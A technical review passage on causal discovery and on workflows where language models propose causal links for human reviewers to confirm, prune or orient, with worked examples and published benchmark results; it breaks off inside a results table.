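# Causal links proposed by language models and checked by people

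## Causal graphs and what data alone cannot settle

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data which variables cause which others. Researchers in fields such as genetics, ecology, epidemiology and neuroscience use it when an experiment would be too expensive, too slow or impossible. Several causal accounts usually fit the same observations equally well, so choosing among them requires information beyond the data. Traditionally, a person who knows the subject has made that choice. In a newer workflow, a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text, suggests causal links, and a person with domain knowledge accepts each link, removes it or sets its direction.

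### What an arrow means

A causal graph consists of variables and of arrows that run from cause to effect. It is also called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG; "acyclic" means that no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Each connection between two variables is a link (much of the literature calls it an edge). As Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) explain in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, an arrow X → Y means that if an experimenter holds every other variable fixed, forcing X to vary will make Y vary too, while forcing Y to vary will do nothing to X.

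*Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example in which smoking (S) causes lung damage (D), and lung damage causes respiratory disease (R). The graph is S → D → R, with no arrow from S to R because smoking in this example affects disease only through lung damage.

Invented figures can illustrate what such a graph implies for data. Suppose that half of a population smokes, that 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have lung damage, and that respiratory disease affects 50% of people with lung damage and 10% of everyone else. Then 26% of smokers have the disease, compared with 14% of non-smokers, so smoking and the disease are correlated. But among people with lung damage, the rate is 50% whether or not they smoke, and among people without it, the rate is 10% either way. Once a doctor knows whether a patient has lung damage, knowing whether the patient smokes doesn't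 improve the prediction. Statisticians say that S and R are conditionally independent given D, or P(R | S, D) = P(R | D).

### Three graphs that no survey can separate

If S and D share a link, D and R share a link, and S and R do not, the arrows can point in four ways.

| Graph | Smoking and disease, overall | Smoking and disease, at a fixed level of lung damage |
|---|---|---|
| S → D → R | associated | independent |
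| S ← D ← R | associated | independent |
| S ← D → R | associated | independent |
| S → D ← R | independent | associated |

In the last row, two arrows meet at D, which makes D a collider. If smoking and respiratory disease were separate causes of lung damage, they would be unrelated in the whole population. But among people with lung damage, non-smokers would be more likely than smokers to have the disease, because something other than smoking must have damaged their lungs. Data can therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs.

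Data alone cannot distinguish those three graphs. The first writes the joint distribution as P(S) · P(D | S) · P(R | D), the second as P(R) · P(D | R) · P(S | D), and the third as P(D) · P(S | D) · P(R | D). All three products reduce to P(S, D) · P(D, R) / P(D). The reversed graph therefore fits the invented population just as well. In that version, 20% of people have the disease, 62.5% of them and about 15.6% of the others have lung damage, and 80% of those with lung damage and 40% of the rest smoke. Every cell of the resulting table is the same as before, so even a survey of ten million people would not show which graph is correct.

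The choice of graph still matters. If S → D → R is true, a population's disease rate would fall from 20% to 14% if everyone gave up smoking. Under either of the other two graphs, it would stay at 20%.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, give the test for membership, which Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved: two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders between variables that have no link of their own. One drawing can then stand for a whole class. It keeps an arrowhead only where every member of the class has it, and it leaves the other links bare. This drawing is the CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), and for the example there are two:

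```
S — D — R      the three tied graphs
S → D ← R      the collider, alone in its class
```

Three variables give 25 possible graphs in 11 classes, and ten variables give more than 10¹⁸ classes. According to Squires and Uhler, computer enumerations up to ten variables suggest that the average class contains about four graphs and that roughly a quarter of classes contain only one.

Besides human knowledge, an experiment or a stronger assumption about the form of the relationship can break a tie. A single experiment may not be enough. Assigning people at random to smoke would separate S → D → R from the other two graphs but leave those two tied. If effects are linear, researchers can infer the direction of an arrow from the data, but only if the random variation does not follow a bell curve. Glymour and colleagues add that direction is generally hard to recover with discrete variables, such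 as yes-or-no medical records, unless one already knows the kind of process that produced them.

### What the algorithms assume

Even identifying the correct class requires assumptions. The basic one, the Markov condition, is that each variable is independent of everything it does not affect once the values of its direct causes are known. Discovery algorithms usually make three more, and each can fail in the smoking example.

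Most causal discovery algorithms assume that there are no hidden common causes. Suppose an unrecorded childhood infection damages the lungs and separately raises the risk of respiratory disease. Among adults with lung damage, non-smokers are then more likely to have had the infection, and so more likely to have the disease. Smoking and disease therefore remain associated among people with the same level of lung damage, and an algorithm without data on the infection will draw a direct link between them that does not exist. The algorithm FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for hidden common causes, but for many links it can report only that there is an arrow, a hidden common cause or both.

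Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph rather than from coincidence. If smoking also protected against respiratory disease by a second route, and that protection exactly offset the harm, the two would look unrelated even though one causes the other. Exact cancellation is extremely unlikely, so the practical concern is near-cancellation. Squires and Uhler give the example of a net effect of 0.0015, which may be indistinguishable from zero in a small sample.

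Acyclicity rules out loops, which is natural when each variable has a date, because causes come before effects. It is less natural for averages over long periods. People with respiratory disease often stop smoking, so "smoking" and "disease" measured over a decade may well cause each other. The usual remedy is to split each variable by date, which makes the graph acyclic again but much larger.

### PC and GES

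The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link whenever a statistical test finds the two variables independent, first outright, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. On the smoking data, the outright tests remove nothing, but S and R test as independent given D, so PC removes the link S — R. PC then looks at every case where two variables are linked to a third but not to each other. If the third variable was not among those given when the other two tested as independent, it must be a collider, and PC draws arrows into it from both. Here D was among them, so PC draws no arrows and returns S — D — R. Adding a variable can let PC draw more arrows. If asbestos exposure, A, is added as a second cause of lung damage, unrelated to smoking, PC finds the collider S → D ← A. The link between D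 and R must then point towards R, because otherwise D would also be a collider for S and R, which the tests have ruled out.

This assumes that the tests give the right answers, and on small samples they often do not. In a sample of 100 people that matches the invented rates, 13 of the 50 smokers and 7 of the 50 non-smokers have the disease. A conventional test at the 5% level cannot distinguish that gap from chance, so PC removes S — R in the first round, before it conditions on lung damage. The links S — D and D — R are strong enough to survive. Because PC separated S from R without conditioning on D, it treats D as a collider and returns S → D ← R, which wrongly shows respiratory disease causing lung damage. With 1,000 people and the same rates, PC would give the right answer.

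The problem gets worse in larger graphs. When PC removes or keeps a link by mistake, later tests condition on sets of neighbours that lack a variable or include one that doesn't belong. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning*, a review of methods for biomedicine, points out that the output can also depend on the order in which the variables reach the algorithm. A variant, PC-Stable, fixes this order dependence by postponing removals to the end of each round. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) traces the small-sample failures of all the main families of algorithms to long sequences of tests in which each result feeds the next and the power to detect real dependence falls. Glymour and colleagues note that, under faithfulness alone, these searches provide no error probabilities for a finite sample and no confidence interval for the graph.

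GES (greedy equivalence search) instead starts with no links. It scores each candidate graph, commonly with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a graph for making the data probable and penalizes each extra parameter. GES adds the link that improves the score most, moves to the equivalence class of the resulting graph, and repeats until no addition helps. It then removes links one at a time for as long as removal improves the score. On the smoking data, it would first add D — R, the strongest association, and then S — D. It would stop there because adding S — R makes the data no more probable once the other two links are in place. The tied graphs get identical scores, so GES also ends at S — D — R.

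With unlimited data, GES and PC converge on the same class. On a small sample the score is an estimate, and a real but modest effect may improve the fit by less than the penalty for an extra parameter. With about 20 people at the invented rates, adding S — D would raise the log-likelihood by roughly 1.3, while the BIC penalty is 1.5, so GES would leave smoking unconnected to anything. Chance can also make a false link improve the score, and because GES takes the best single step each time, an early mistake affects later steps. Simulations suggest that score-based methods do somewhat better than pure testing at a given sample size, though Squires and Uhler say that theory does not yet explain the trade-off well.

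### Scoring a graph

To say how wrong a graph is, one needs a reference graph and a way of counting. The commonest count, both in causal discovery generally and in the work that brings in language models, is the structural Hamming distance, or SHD: the number of links that are missing, extra or wrongly directed. Precision is the share of the arrows in the estimated graph that are true, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the estimated graph contains. With S → D → R as the truth, four mistakes look like this:

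| Estimated graph | What went wrong | SHD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → D → R, plus S → R | an indirect effect drawn as a direct one | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| S → D ← R | PC's error with 100 people | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D → R only | GES's error with 20 people, if somebody then directs the link correctly | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| S ← D ← R | every arrow reversed | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first three graphs have the same SHD, but the first would be far more useful than the other two to a researcher who wanted to know whether quitting smoking prevents disease. The last graph has the worst scores in the table, yet it fits the data exactly as well as the true graph does. An algorithm that relies on independences alone could avoid this error only by leaving the arrowheads off.

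SHD has another weakness when true links are few. With 20 variables and 20 true links, an empty graph has an SHD of 20. A graph that finds half of the true links and adds 12 false ones has an SHD of 22, so it scores worse than the empty graph. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) guards against this with a negative control. For each simulated data set, it draws a random graph with as many links as the method found and reports how often the random graph does at least as well. Published SHDs are hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind.

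In the benchmark *CausalArena* (2026), most current methods have middling precision and recall. Replacing 200 rows of observations with rows from experiments brought only modest gains or improved one measure at the expense of the other. Results on real data are no better. Glymour and colleagues describe a widely used set of protein measurements from human cells for which experts have drawn a reference graph. Several reanalyses by various methods have generally failed to recover that graph.

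### Drawing graphs by hand

Given this record, it is not surprising that most people who use causal graphs draw them by hand. Ankan and Textor (2025), in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, observe that many researchers build their graphs manually and that the algorithms remain hard to use, partly because they tend to produce results that contradict what is already known. In health research, the researcher normally draws the graph to decide which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect. The graph is only rarely the output of a statistical analysis, according to Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024) in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*.

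*Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health papers from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs. Only 144 made a graph available. The median graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows, and only eight papers cited literature to support an arrow. None reported checking whether its graph was compatible with its data. The sample leans towards users of DAGitty, a free tool for drawing and analysing graphs that can run such checks, so the rate of checking across the field is unlikely to be much higher.

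Guides to drawing causal graphs differ on where to start. Of the 11 that Poppe and colleagues found, six add an arrow where theory suggests an effect, and two start with every possible arrow and remove those that someone can argue against. Tennant and colleagues agree with the second approach that leaving out an arrow is what needs justifying, because an arrow allows for an effect of any size, however small, while a missing arrow asserts that there is none. This seems logically right, but it takes a lot of work, since 12 variables make 66 pairs and 40 make 780. Both approaches rely on domain knowledge, yet none of the 11 guides describes how to consult the experts who have it.

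Discovery algorithms do not remove the need for those experts either. In a 2024 case study cited in *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), Gururaghavendran and Murray found that algorithms could perform about as well as expert knowledge. But they advised novices against using the algorithms, because choosing one, setting its parameters and judging its assumptions all took expertise.

The workflow with a language model tries to join the two traditions. It starts from statistical evidence, such as the undirected graph S — D — R that PC returns. The model then proposes links that nobody has yet accepted, with or without a direction, perhaps S → D, D → R and a direct S → R. To spare a human reviewer from answering 66 questions, a rule selects the proposals worth reviewing. The reviewer can confirm that a link belongs in the graph, prune it, or orient it by deciding which end is the cause. In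 the example, a reviewer who knows that smoking harms people only through their lungs would prune S → R and orient the link between S and D as S → D. When the graph is updated, the link between D and R must then become D → R, because the opposite direction would create a collider at D, which the data exclude.

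## How a language model proposes causal links

A language model can propose causal links between the variables in a data set without being given the data, because its training text contains many statements about cause and effect, such as what smoking does to lungs or what rain does to rivers. Its proposals depend heavily on the prompt. Researchers have given models the variable names alone, with background text, or with statistical results from the data.

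### Names, background text and statistics

Most studies have given the model only variable names. *CausalBN-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists 24 earlier evaluations, 17 of which did this. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that methods built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the leading causal algorithms at recovering graphs. Later results are more mixed.

A variable's name can mislead a language model. A standard test network about a chest clinic has a variable called "Asia" for whether the patient has visited Asia. If a model takes the name to mean the continent, the name gives no reason to connect the variable with lung disease. Zhou and colleagues tried both clearer names and explanatory text from Wikipedia and other encyclopedias. The text helped when the names were already clear, but not when they were obscure. They also gave the models the data as a table of 500 rows,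 but only the latest commercial models they tested could make good use of the numbers. They conclude that models work from the meanings of words rather than from numerical distributions.

In the smoking example, the names and background text describe smoking in general but not the particular people in the data. A model will therefore probably propose the direct link S → R, which is wrong for this population.

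Asking a language model about variables one pair at a time can lead it to propose more false links. *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) compared several ways of getting a causal graph from GPT-4o and two smaller models. On graphs of up to ten variables, asking GPT-4o about pairs produced 1.49 false links for every true link in the reference graph, while a single request for the whole graph produced 0.26. Questions about three variables at a time did no better than pairs. A likely reason is that a question about only smoking and respiratory disease doesn't tell the model that lung damage is also in the graph, so an indirect effect looks like a direct one. However, GPT-4o missed 39% of the true links when asked for the whole graph, against 18% when asked about pairs.

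### Statistical causal prompting

In *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025), Takayama, Okuda and colleagues give GPT-4 a summary of what a causal discovery algorithm found, then give GPT-4's answers to the algorithm as prior knowledge. They call the first step statistical causal prompting.

The procedure starts by running a causal discovery algorithm on the data as usual. The researchers used PC, Exact Search and DirectLiNGAM. Exact Search looks for the best-scoring graph overall, whereas GES changes one link at a time. DirectLiNGAM assumes that effects are linear and that random variation doesn't follow a bell curve, which lets it determine the direction of every arrow and estimate its strength. The researchers also reran each algorithm on 1,000 resampled copies of the data. An arrow's bootstrap probability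 is the share of copies in which it appears.

Next, GPT-4 gets a question about every ordered pair of variables, so 6 questions for three variables and 110 for eleven. The prompt describes the subject, the variables and the data, and includes whether the algorithm found a direct effect of one variable on the other. GPT-4 has to explain, using domain knowledge, whether that finding is plausible. The researchers varied the statistics in this prompt. One version listed the links the algorithm had found, and others added bootstrap probabilities, estimated effect sizes or both. A comparison version contained no statistics.

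A second prompt then presents GPT-4's explanation as an expert's reply and asks, yes or no, whether changing the first variable will directly or indirectly affect the second. The researchers measure the probability that GPT-4 assigns to "yes" five times and take the mean. They forbid the arrow if the mean is below 0.05 and require it if the mean is 0.95 or more. Otherwise, the algorithm decides from the data. They then run the algorithm again with these constraints, although Exact Search can accept only the prohibitions.

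With invented probabilities, the smoking example might go like this:

| Effect in question | Probability of "yes" | Instruction to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| S → D | 0.99 | force |
| D → S | 0.01 | forbid |
| D → R | 0.98 | force |
| R → D | 0.30 | leave open |
| S → R | 0.97 | force |
| R → S | 0.40 | leave open |

The answers about smoking and lung damage settle the direction of a link, which the data could not. The "yes" for S → R is correct because the question covers indirect effects, but an arrow in a causal graph represents a direct effect. An algorithm that followed the instruction literally would therefore draw a link that a reviewer should remove. DirectLiNGAM should be less affected, since it uses the instructions to decide which variables come earlier in the causal order, and an indirect effect is enough to determine that.

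Takayama and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets with reference graphs. The table gives the structural Hamming distance (SHD) between the final graph and the reference graph, so lower is better. The last column shows the range across the kinds of statistics.

| Data set | Algorithm | Data alone | GPT-4 without statistics | GPT-4 with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 5 variables | PC | 8 | 3 | 3–4 |
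| | Exact Search | 5 | 4 | 4–5 |
| | DirectLiNGAM | 8 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Climate, 6 variables | PC | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| | Exact Search | 6 | 5 | 5–6 |
| | DirectLiNGAM | 10 | 4 | 4–8 |
| Proteins, 11 variables | PC | 24 | 15 | 23–25 |
| | Exact Search | 31 | 17 | 16–17 |
| | DirectLiNGAM | 29 | 17 | 15–22 |

GPT-4's knowledge improved all nine results. Adding statistics to the prompt, the distinctive part of the method, helped much less. Of the 24 runs with statistics, 2 had a lower (better) SHD than the matching run without them, 10 had the same SHD and 12 had a higher one. The researchers conclude that statistics can improve the result further, as happened in those two runs. They also note that statistics often moved GPT-4's own answers closer to the reference graph, before the algorithm used them.

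The worst case was PC on the protein data. When the prompt listed the links that PC had found, GPT-4 wrongly affirmed 53% of the arrows missing from the reference graph, up from 11% without the list. The final SHD was 25, slightly worse than with PC alone. The researchers note that the reference graph for these data came partly from a statistical analysis and that PC's first result was already fairly close to it, so there was less for GPT-4 to correct. That doesn't explain why the version without statistics still cut the SHD from 24 to 15.

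### One explanation can decide a link

GPT-4 may have been trained on the answers for public data sets, so Takayama and colleagues also tested it on unpublished health-screening records, from which they deliberately took a biased sample. Without GPT-4's answers, DirectLiNGAM drew an arrow from HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, to age. With them, it drew no arrows to age and correctly drew one from age to HbA1c. This is good evidence that a language model can remove absurd arrows even when the data were not in its training data. It is little evidence about specialist knowledge, because people don't need medical training to know that blood sugar doesn't make them older.

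Adding statistics to the prompt could raise or lower GPT-4's probability for an effect that really exists. Without statistics, its probability for an effect of age on diastolic blood pressure was 0.001, low enough to forbid the link. With effect sizes and bootstrap probabilities, it rose to 0.926. But for the effect of age on HbA1c, the probability fell from 0.986 without statistics to 0.046 with effect sizes, enough to change the link from forced to forbidden. The biased sample supported this link only weakly, and GPT-4's answer followed the sample.

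To test how much the statistics affected the answers, the researchers put made-up figures into the prompt. For impossible effects, such as HbA1c on age, the probability stayed below 0.00001 whatever the figures were. For the effect of age on HbA1c, the answers were erratic. The mean probability was 0.0493 with a stated effect size of 1.25, but 0.9833 with 1.30. Under the method's thresholds, the first probability rules out the arrow and the second requires it, although the two prompts are practically the same.

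The researchers found no critical medical error in either explanation. The texts differed in tone and emphasis, and the researchers attributed the gap to chance in how GPT-4 generates long passages. Averaging five measurements can't remove this variation, because all five follow the same explanation. A safer design would generate several explanations and send the link to a person when those explanations lead to different answers. Takayama and colleagues recommend that experts read the explanations, but add that this becomes impractical as the number of pairs grows.

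### Drafting first and testing afterwards

In two methods from early 2026, the language model drafts a graph, which is then tested against the data. *DMCD*, by KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues at Causify AI (2026), gives GPT-5.2 the names, descriptions and units of all the variables in a single prompt. GPT-5.2 returns a full graph but may leave out variables that seem irrelevant.

Statistical tests then check every pair of variables in the draft graph. Some pairs are associated in the data although the graph implies that they should be independent, which suggests a missing link. Others are linked in the graph but show little sign of dependence in the data, which suggests a false link. DMCD sends both kinds of mismatch back to GPT-5.2, which decides how to revise the graph and may keep a link despite the evidence against it.

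A model is sometimes right to keep a link that a test result contradicts. In the smoking example, a sample of 100 people was too small to show the real association between smoking and disease, and a strict rule would have penalized a correct graph. But a model that can overrule the data can also keep links that are wrong, and the results do not show how often that happened. KaPatel and colleagues report no scores for the unrevised draft.

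DMCD was tested on three kinds of data. The usual measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low.

| Data | F1 of DMCD | Best F1 of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated chemical plant, 33 variables | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Weather and ecosystem measurements, 6 variables | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| IT monitoring, 7 to 13 variables, seven versions | 0.42 to 0.82 | 0.27 to 0.45 |

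DMCD had the highest F1 on every dataset, though every method did badly on the chemical plant data. KaPatel and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers instead of running those methods themselves. One expert drew the reference graph for the weather data.

*CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical score, the BIC, to choose between causal graphs. It starts with two candidates, one from a language model (Alibaba's Qwen3) and one from a statistical method, and keeps whichever has the better BIC. The model then proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time. A checker rejects any change that creates a loop or refers to an arrow that isn't there, and accepts the rest only if they improve the BIC. The model receives a list of its rejected proposals so that it doesn't repeat them, and the search stops after five statistical rejections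 in a row.

The checker rejected 61% of the proposals from the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters as structurally invalid and accepted 21%. For the model with 32 billion parameters, it rejected 40% as structurally invalid and accepted 31%.

On Alarm, a network of 37 variables for monitoring patients, the larger Qwen3 model alone had an SHD of 61.8. AVICI, a neural network that predicts causal graphs from data, had 19.4 by itself, and combining the two lowered it to 17.8, so most of the accuracy came from AVICI. On Cancer, a network of five variables, Qwen3 alone made no mistakes, while the system that started from the FCI algorithm ended with an SHD of 1.2 at best.

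The score can be used to judge directions here only because the data include experiments, in which Peng and colleagues simulated interventions on every variable in turn. With purely observational data, the tied graphs from the smoking example have the same BIC, so the checker would reject a change from S ← D → R to the correct S → D → R because the score would not improve. The system would then discard knowledge about direction that the data lack. For observational data, it makes more sense to use the score to decide whether a link exists and leave tied directions to the reviewer.

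### Ten wordings of one request

If a model's proposals change with the wording of the prompt, a reviewer needs to know which ones are stable. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo only the names of a set of variables and asked for the causal links among them. They repeated the request in ten different wordings, all written by GPT-4, and counted the links that appeared in at least a third, half or two-thirds of the answers.

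| Case study | Variables | Links in the experts' graph | In 33% of answers | In 50% | In 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (football matches) | 9 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| COVID-19 in the UK | 17 | 37 | 27 | 20 | 13 |
| Diarrhoea in Indian children | 28 | 68 | 34 | 25 | 9 |
| ForMed (reoffending by mentally ill prisoners) | 56 | 95 | 32 | 7 | 0 |

Agreement fell quickly as the number of variables grew. With 56 variables, no link appeared in two-thirds of the answers. Differences in prompt wording may not be the only cause, since GPT-4 also gives slightly different answers to identical prompts, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Agreement also does not prove that a link is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

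Constantinou and colleagues then gave these links to seven discovery algorithms as three kinds of constraint, using real data from the four case studies. Required links had to appear in the final graph with the stated direction. An initial graph gave the search a place to start, so an algorithm could drop any link that the data did not support. A temporal order only ruled out the reverse of each link. For example, if lockdown causes less travel, travel cannot cause lockdown.

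Required links helped most, bringing the graphs closer on average to those drawn by experts for each algorithm. Initial graphs helped less consistently. Temporal order gave mixed results, lowering F1 by 3% on COVID-19 and 2.1% on diarrhoea. F1 hardly improved on Sports, where required links at the 33% level raised it by only 0.2%.

Required links from the 33% level brought the largest average gain, although the researchers had expected the most stable links to work best. Links from the 67% level avoided the worst outcomes but also missed the best, partly because that level supplied fewer links, and none at all for ForMed. When choosing what to show a reviewer, a strict agreement rule would save time but discard many useful proposals. That is a disadvantage because a person can reject a bad proposal much more easily than notice a missing one.

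Every kind of constraint worsened the BIC, so the graphs that looked more like the experts' fitted the data less well. Constantinou and colleagues attribute this to experts drawing graphs without regard for the number of parameters. The result could also mean that some links were wrong. GPT-4 and the experts draw on the same published knowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The researchers say they cannot know whether the links are correct.

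### When the model also chooses the variables

In the experiments described so far, the model received a list of variables, but a health researcher planning a study often starts without one. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, asked models to draw the causal graph for a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease in adults.

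The researchers gave GPT-4o four types of prompt. One only stated the task, another added a worked example, a third gave instructions from a published tutorial, and the last told the model to reason step by step. They also gave the first prompt to o1, an OpenAI model optimized for reasoning. They ran each of these five setups three times, producing 15 graphs. They then checked whether each graph included seven factors from a standard cardiovascular risk score: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking.

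All 15 graphs left out race, and seven of them included the other six factors. Six graphs left out cholesterol, including all three from o1, which is strange in a study of statins. The step-by-step prompt produced the most complete graphs, which left out only race in each run. One graph, from the tutorial prompt, contained a loop, with arrows in both directions between statin use and cholesterol.

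In one run with a worked example, four of the ten sources that GPT-4o listed to support its proposed links did not exist. A reviewer who judges a link by its reference would have to look the reference up.

The study is small, and it measured which variables appeared, not whether the arrows between them were right. Also, a risk score is a list of predictors, and a good predictor need not belong in a causal graph. Even so, the omission of race shows a gap in any workflow where people only check proposed links. A reviewer can correctly accept every link and still end up with a graph that lacks a common cause, so someone also has to look for missing variables.

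### Graphs that models may have memorized

Most tests of how well language models propose causal links use a small set of reference networks that researchers have reused for decades. The bnlearn repository publishes many of them as files that list every arrow. A model trained on the web may have memorized those lists, in which case a high score shows only that it can reproduce them.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested for recitation by giving a model the name of a network and asking for its arrows. For Asia, the chest-clinic network, the answer was almost perfect and left out only one variable, which combines two others. For Sports, the model listed the right number of arrows, 15, but only two were correct. For Property, a network about UK real estate, none of its arrows were correct. Constantinou and colleagues used both Sports and Property as case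 studies, so recitation probably doesn't explain their results on Sports, at least if GPT-4 Turbo resembles the model in this test.

Babakov and colleagues built their benchmark with training-data contamination in mind. Of its 35 graphs, 21 come from academic papers, most of which show the graph only as a picture. They also tested for contamination by asking models to list a network's variables given only its source. If the list was nearly complete, they then asked for the arrows. GPT-4o listed every variable in the Cancer and Asia networks and 95% of those in Alarm. The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gave only one name for Alarm, and it was wrong.

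This is an improvement, but it has limitations. The graphs from papers are small, with a median of 14 variables against 42 for the public ones, because the researchers had to copy them by eye. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of the variables after receiving the text of the source papers, so the descriptions may contain hints about the answers. And even if a model fails to list a network's variables, its training data may still have included the network's causal claims in some other form.

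Zhou and colleagues offer less protection against recitation, since all 15 of their networks come from bnlearn. Their benchmark is better suited to comparing prompts than to showing how a model would do on a new problem. Still, their scores suggest that recitation had limits, at least for the 19 older models they tested. When asked whether two variables have a direct link, those models had an average F1 of 0.41 on Asia and only 0.13 on Hailfinder, a weather network with more than 50 variables, although both networks are public.

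Disguising the networks is another defence. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) tested 26 public networks, withholding their names from the model and giving the variables aliases. For the weather and IT data, KaPatel and colleagues replaced the variable names with neutral codes, rewrote the descriptions and removed the data sets' names. F1 on the weather data was 0.79, no worse than before, but on two versions of the IT data it fell from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49. When they removed all the descriptions of the chemical plant, leaving only codes, F1 dropped from 0.21 to 0.07 and the SHD rose from 44 to 147. GPT-5.2 had evidently relied on the descriptions rather than on a memorised graph.

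By contrast, the prompt that Peng and colleagues print names the Asia network. Their perfect and near-perfect scores for Qwen3 alone on Cancer and Asia therefore deserve little weight. Other recent papers are more cautious about public networks. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) treats its results on them as supplementary evidence for this reason, and *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) reports the protein data separately after a contamination test suggested earlier exposure to them.

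### How far the old failures persist

Models still do much worse on larger graphs. Across all 35 of Babakov and colleagues' graphs, GPT-4o's drafts contained about a third of the true links but averaged as many errors as there were true links, the same score an empty graph would get. Qwen3, a newer model, shows the same pattern in Peng and colleagues' results. On Alarm, which has 46 links, the larger model's SHD was 61.8, worse than an empty graph's. On Child, which has 20 variables and 25 links, it was 25.4.

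Models also still propose too many links. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, a model working without data found nearly all the true links in several public networks but added many false ones. GPT-5.2 has the same problem to a lesser degree, even after statistical checks. On the weather data, DMCD recovered 99% of the true arrows, but about 39% of the arrows in its graphs were false. When a person reviews the graph, extra links are better than missing ones, because removing a false link takes one decision and finding a missing one may take much longer. However, the reviewer of a large graph spends most of their time on false proposals.

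Answers still vary from run to run, though less than in Constantinou and colleagues' experiment. KaPatel and colleagues ran DMCD ten times on each data set with identical settings. The standard deviation of F1 was usually below 0.1, but it was 0.19 on one version of the IT data, where the mean was 0.42. KaPatel and colleagues suggest keeping only the links that most runs propose. That could leave very few links on a graph the size of ForMed, where only 7 appeared in half of GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

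Published tests lag behind the newest models. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery*, which appeared in November 2026, uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Stronger models will probably make fewer errors that come from ignorance, such as leaving cholesterol out of a statin study, but they have no such advantage when the prompt lacks the necessary facts. For example, variable names can't show whether smoking affects disease only through lung damage in a particular group of people, and a reviewer who knows that group may be the only source for this information.

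## Choosing which links to ask a person about

A graph with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a possible question for the reviewer. With 20 variables there are 190 questions, which would take more than six hours at two minutes each. With 76 variables there are 2,850, which would take about 95 hours. Most of the answers would be "no link", because causal graphs usually contain only a small share of the possible links.

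Researchers have tried to shorten the list of links to ask about based on how much algorithms disagree, how much information an answer should provide, or a score that combines statistics with a language model's confidence. In all of their tests, a simulated expert or a language model gave the answers, so the results show how well a rule picks questions but not how well people answer them.

### Asking where algorithms disagree

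*CauTion* (Peng, Wu et al., 2026) runs three discovery algorithms on the same data and consults a language model only about pairs on which they differ. The algorithms are PC, GES and CaMML, a Bayesian search that gives every link a direction. Each algorithm has one vote on each pair, for an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no link. An undirected link counts as half a vote for each direction. If all three votes match, CauTion accepts the result. Otherwise, the pair is disputed. With plenty of data on the smoking example, all three algorithms leave out S — R, so CauTion accepts that there is no link. PC and GES return S — D and D — R without arrowheads, so both pairs are disputed.

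CauTion then estimates how far to trust the language model. The model judges 30 pairs on which the algorithms agree, and the agreed results serve as the answer key. For the algorithms' own accuracy, CauTion compares each one with the majority of the others. If m is the model's accuracy and a is the algorithms', the weight of the model's answer is

α = (m − 0.5)³ / [(m − 0.5)³ + (a − 0.5)³]

with separate weights for whether a link exists and which way it points. An accuracy below 0.5, the level of guessing, counts as 0.5. The model's answer can overturn the algorithms' vote only if the margin of that vote is below α/(1 − α), so CauTion doesn't ask when the margin is larger.

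This makes the number of questions sensitive to the calibration. Suppose the algorithms are 90% accurate and the model gets 24 of its 30 test pairs right. The threshold is then 0.42. A two-to-one vote among equally reliable algorithms has a margin of 0.33, which is below the threshold, so CauTion asks the model. If the model gets 23 right, the threshold falls to 0.30, and CauTion settles every such vote without asking it.

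If the resulting graph contains a loop, the model can reverse or remove links in the loop whose votes were close. If a loop remains, CauTion repeatedly deletes the link with the weakest support until no loops are left.

The main tests used six public networks, 5,000 rows of data and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model.

| Network | Variables | Pairs | Disputed pairs | SHD of CauTion | Best SHD of the other methods |
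|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance | 27 | 351 | 26 | 13 | 20 |
| Water | 32 | 496 | 31 | 39 | 42 |
| Alarm | 37 | 666 | 23 | 5 | 8 |
| Barley | 48 | 1,128 | 70 | 43 | 54 |
| Win95pts | 76 | 2,850 | 96 | 28 | 40 |

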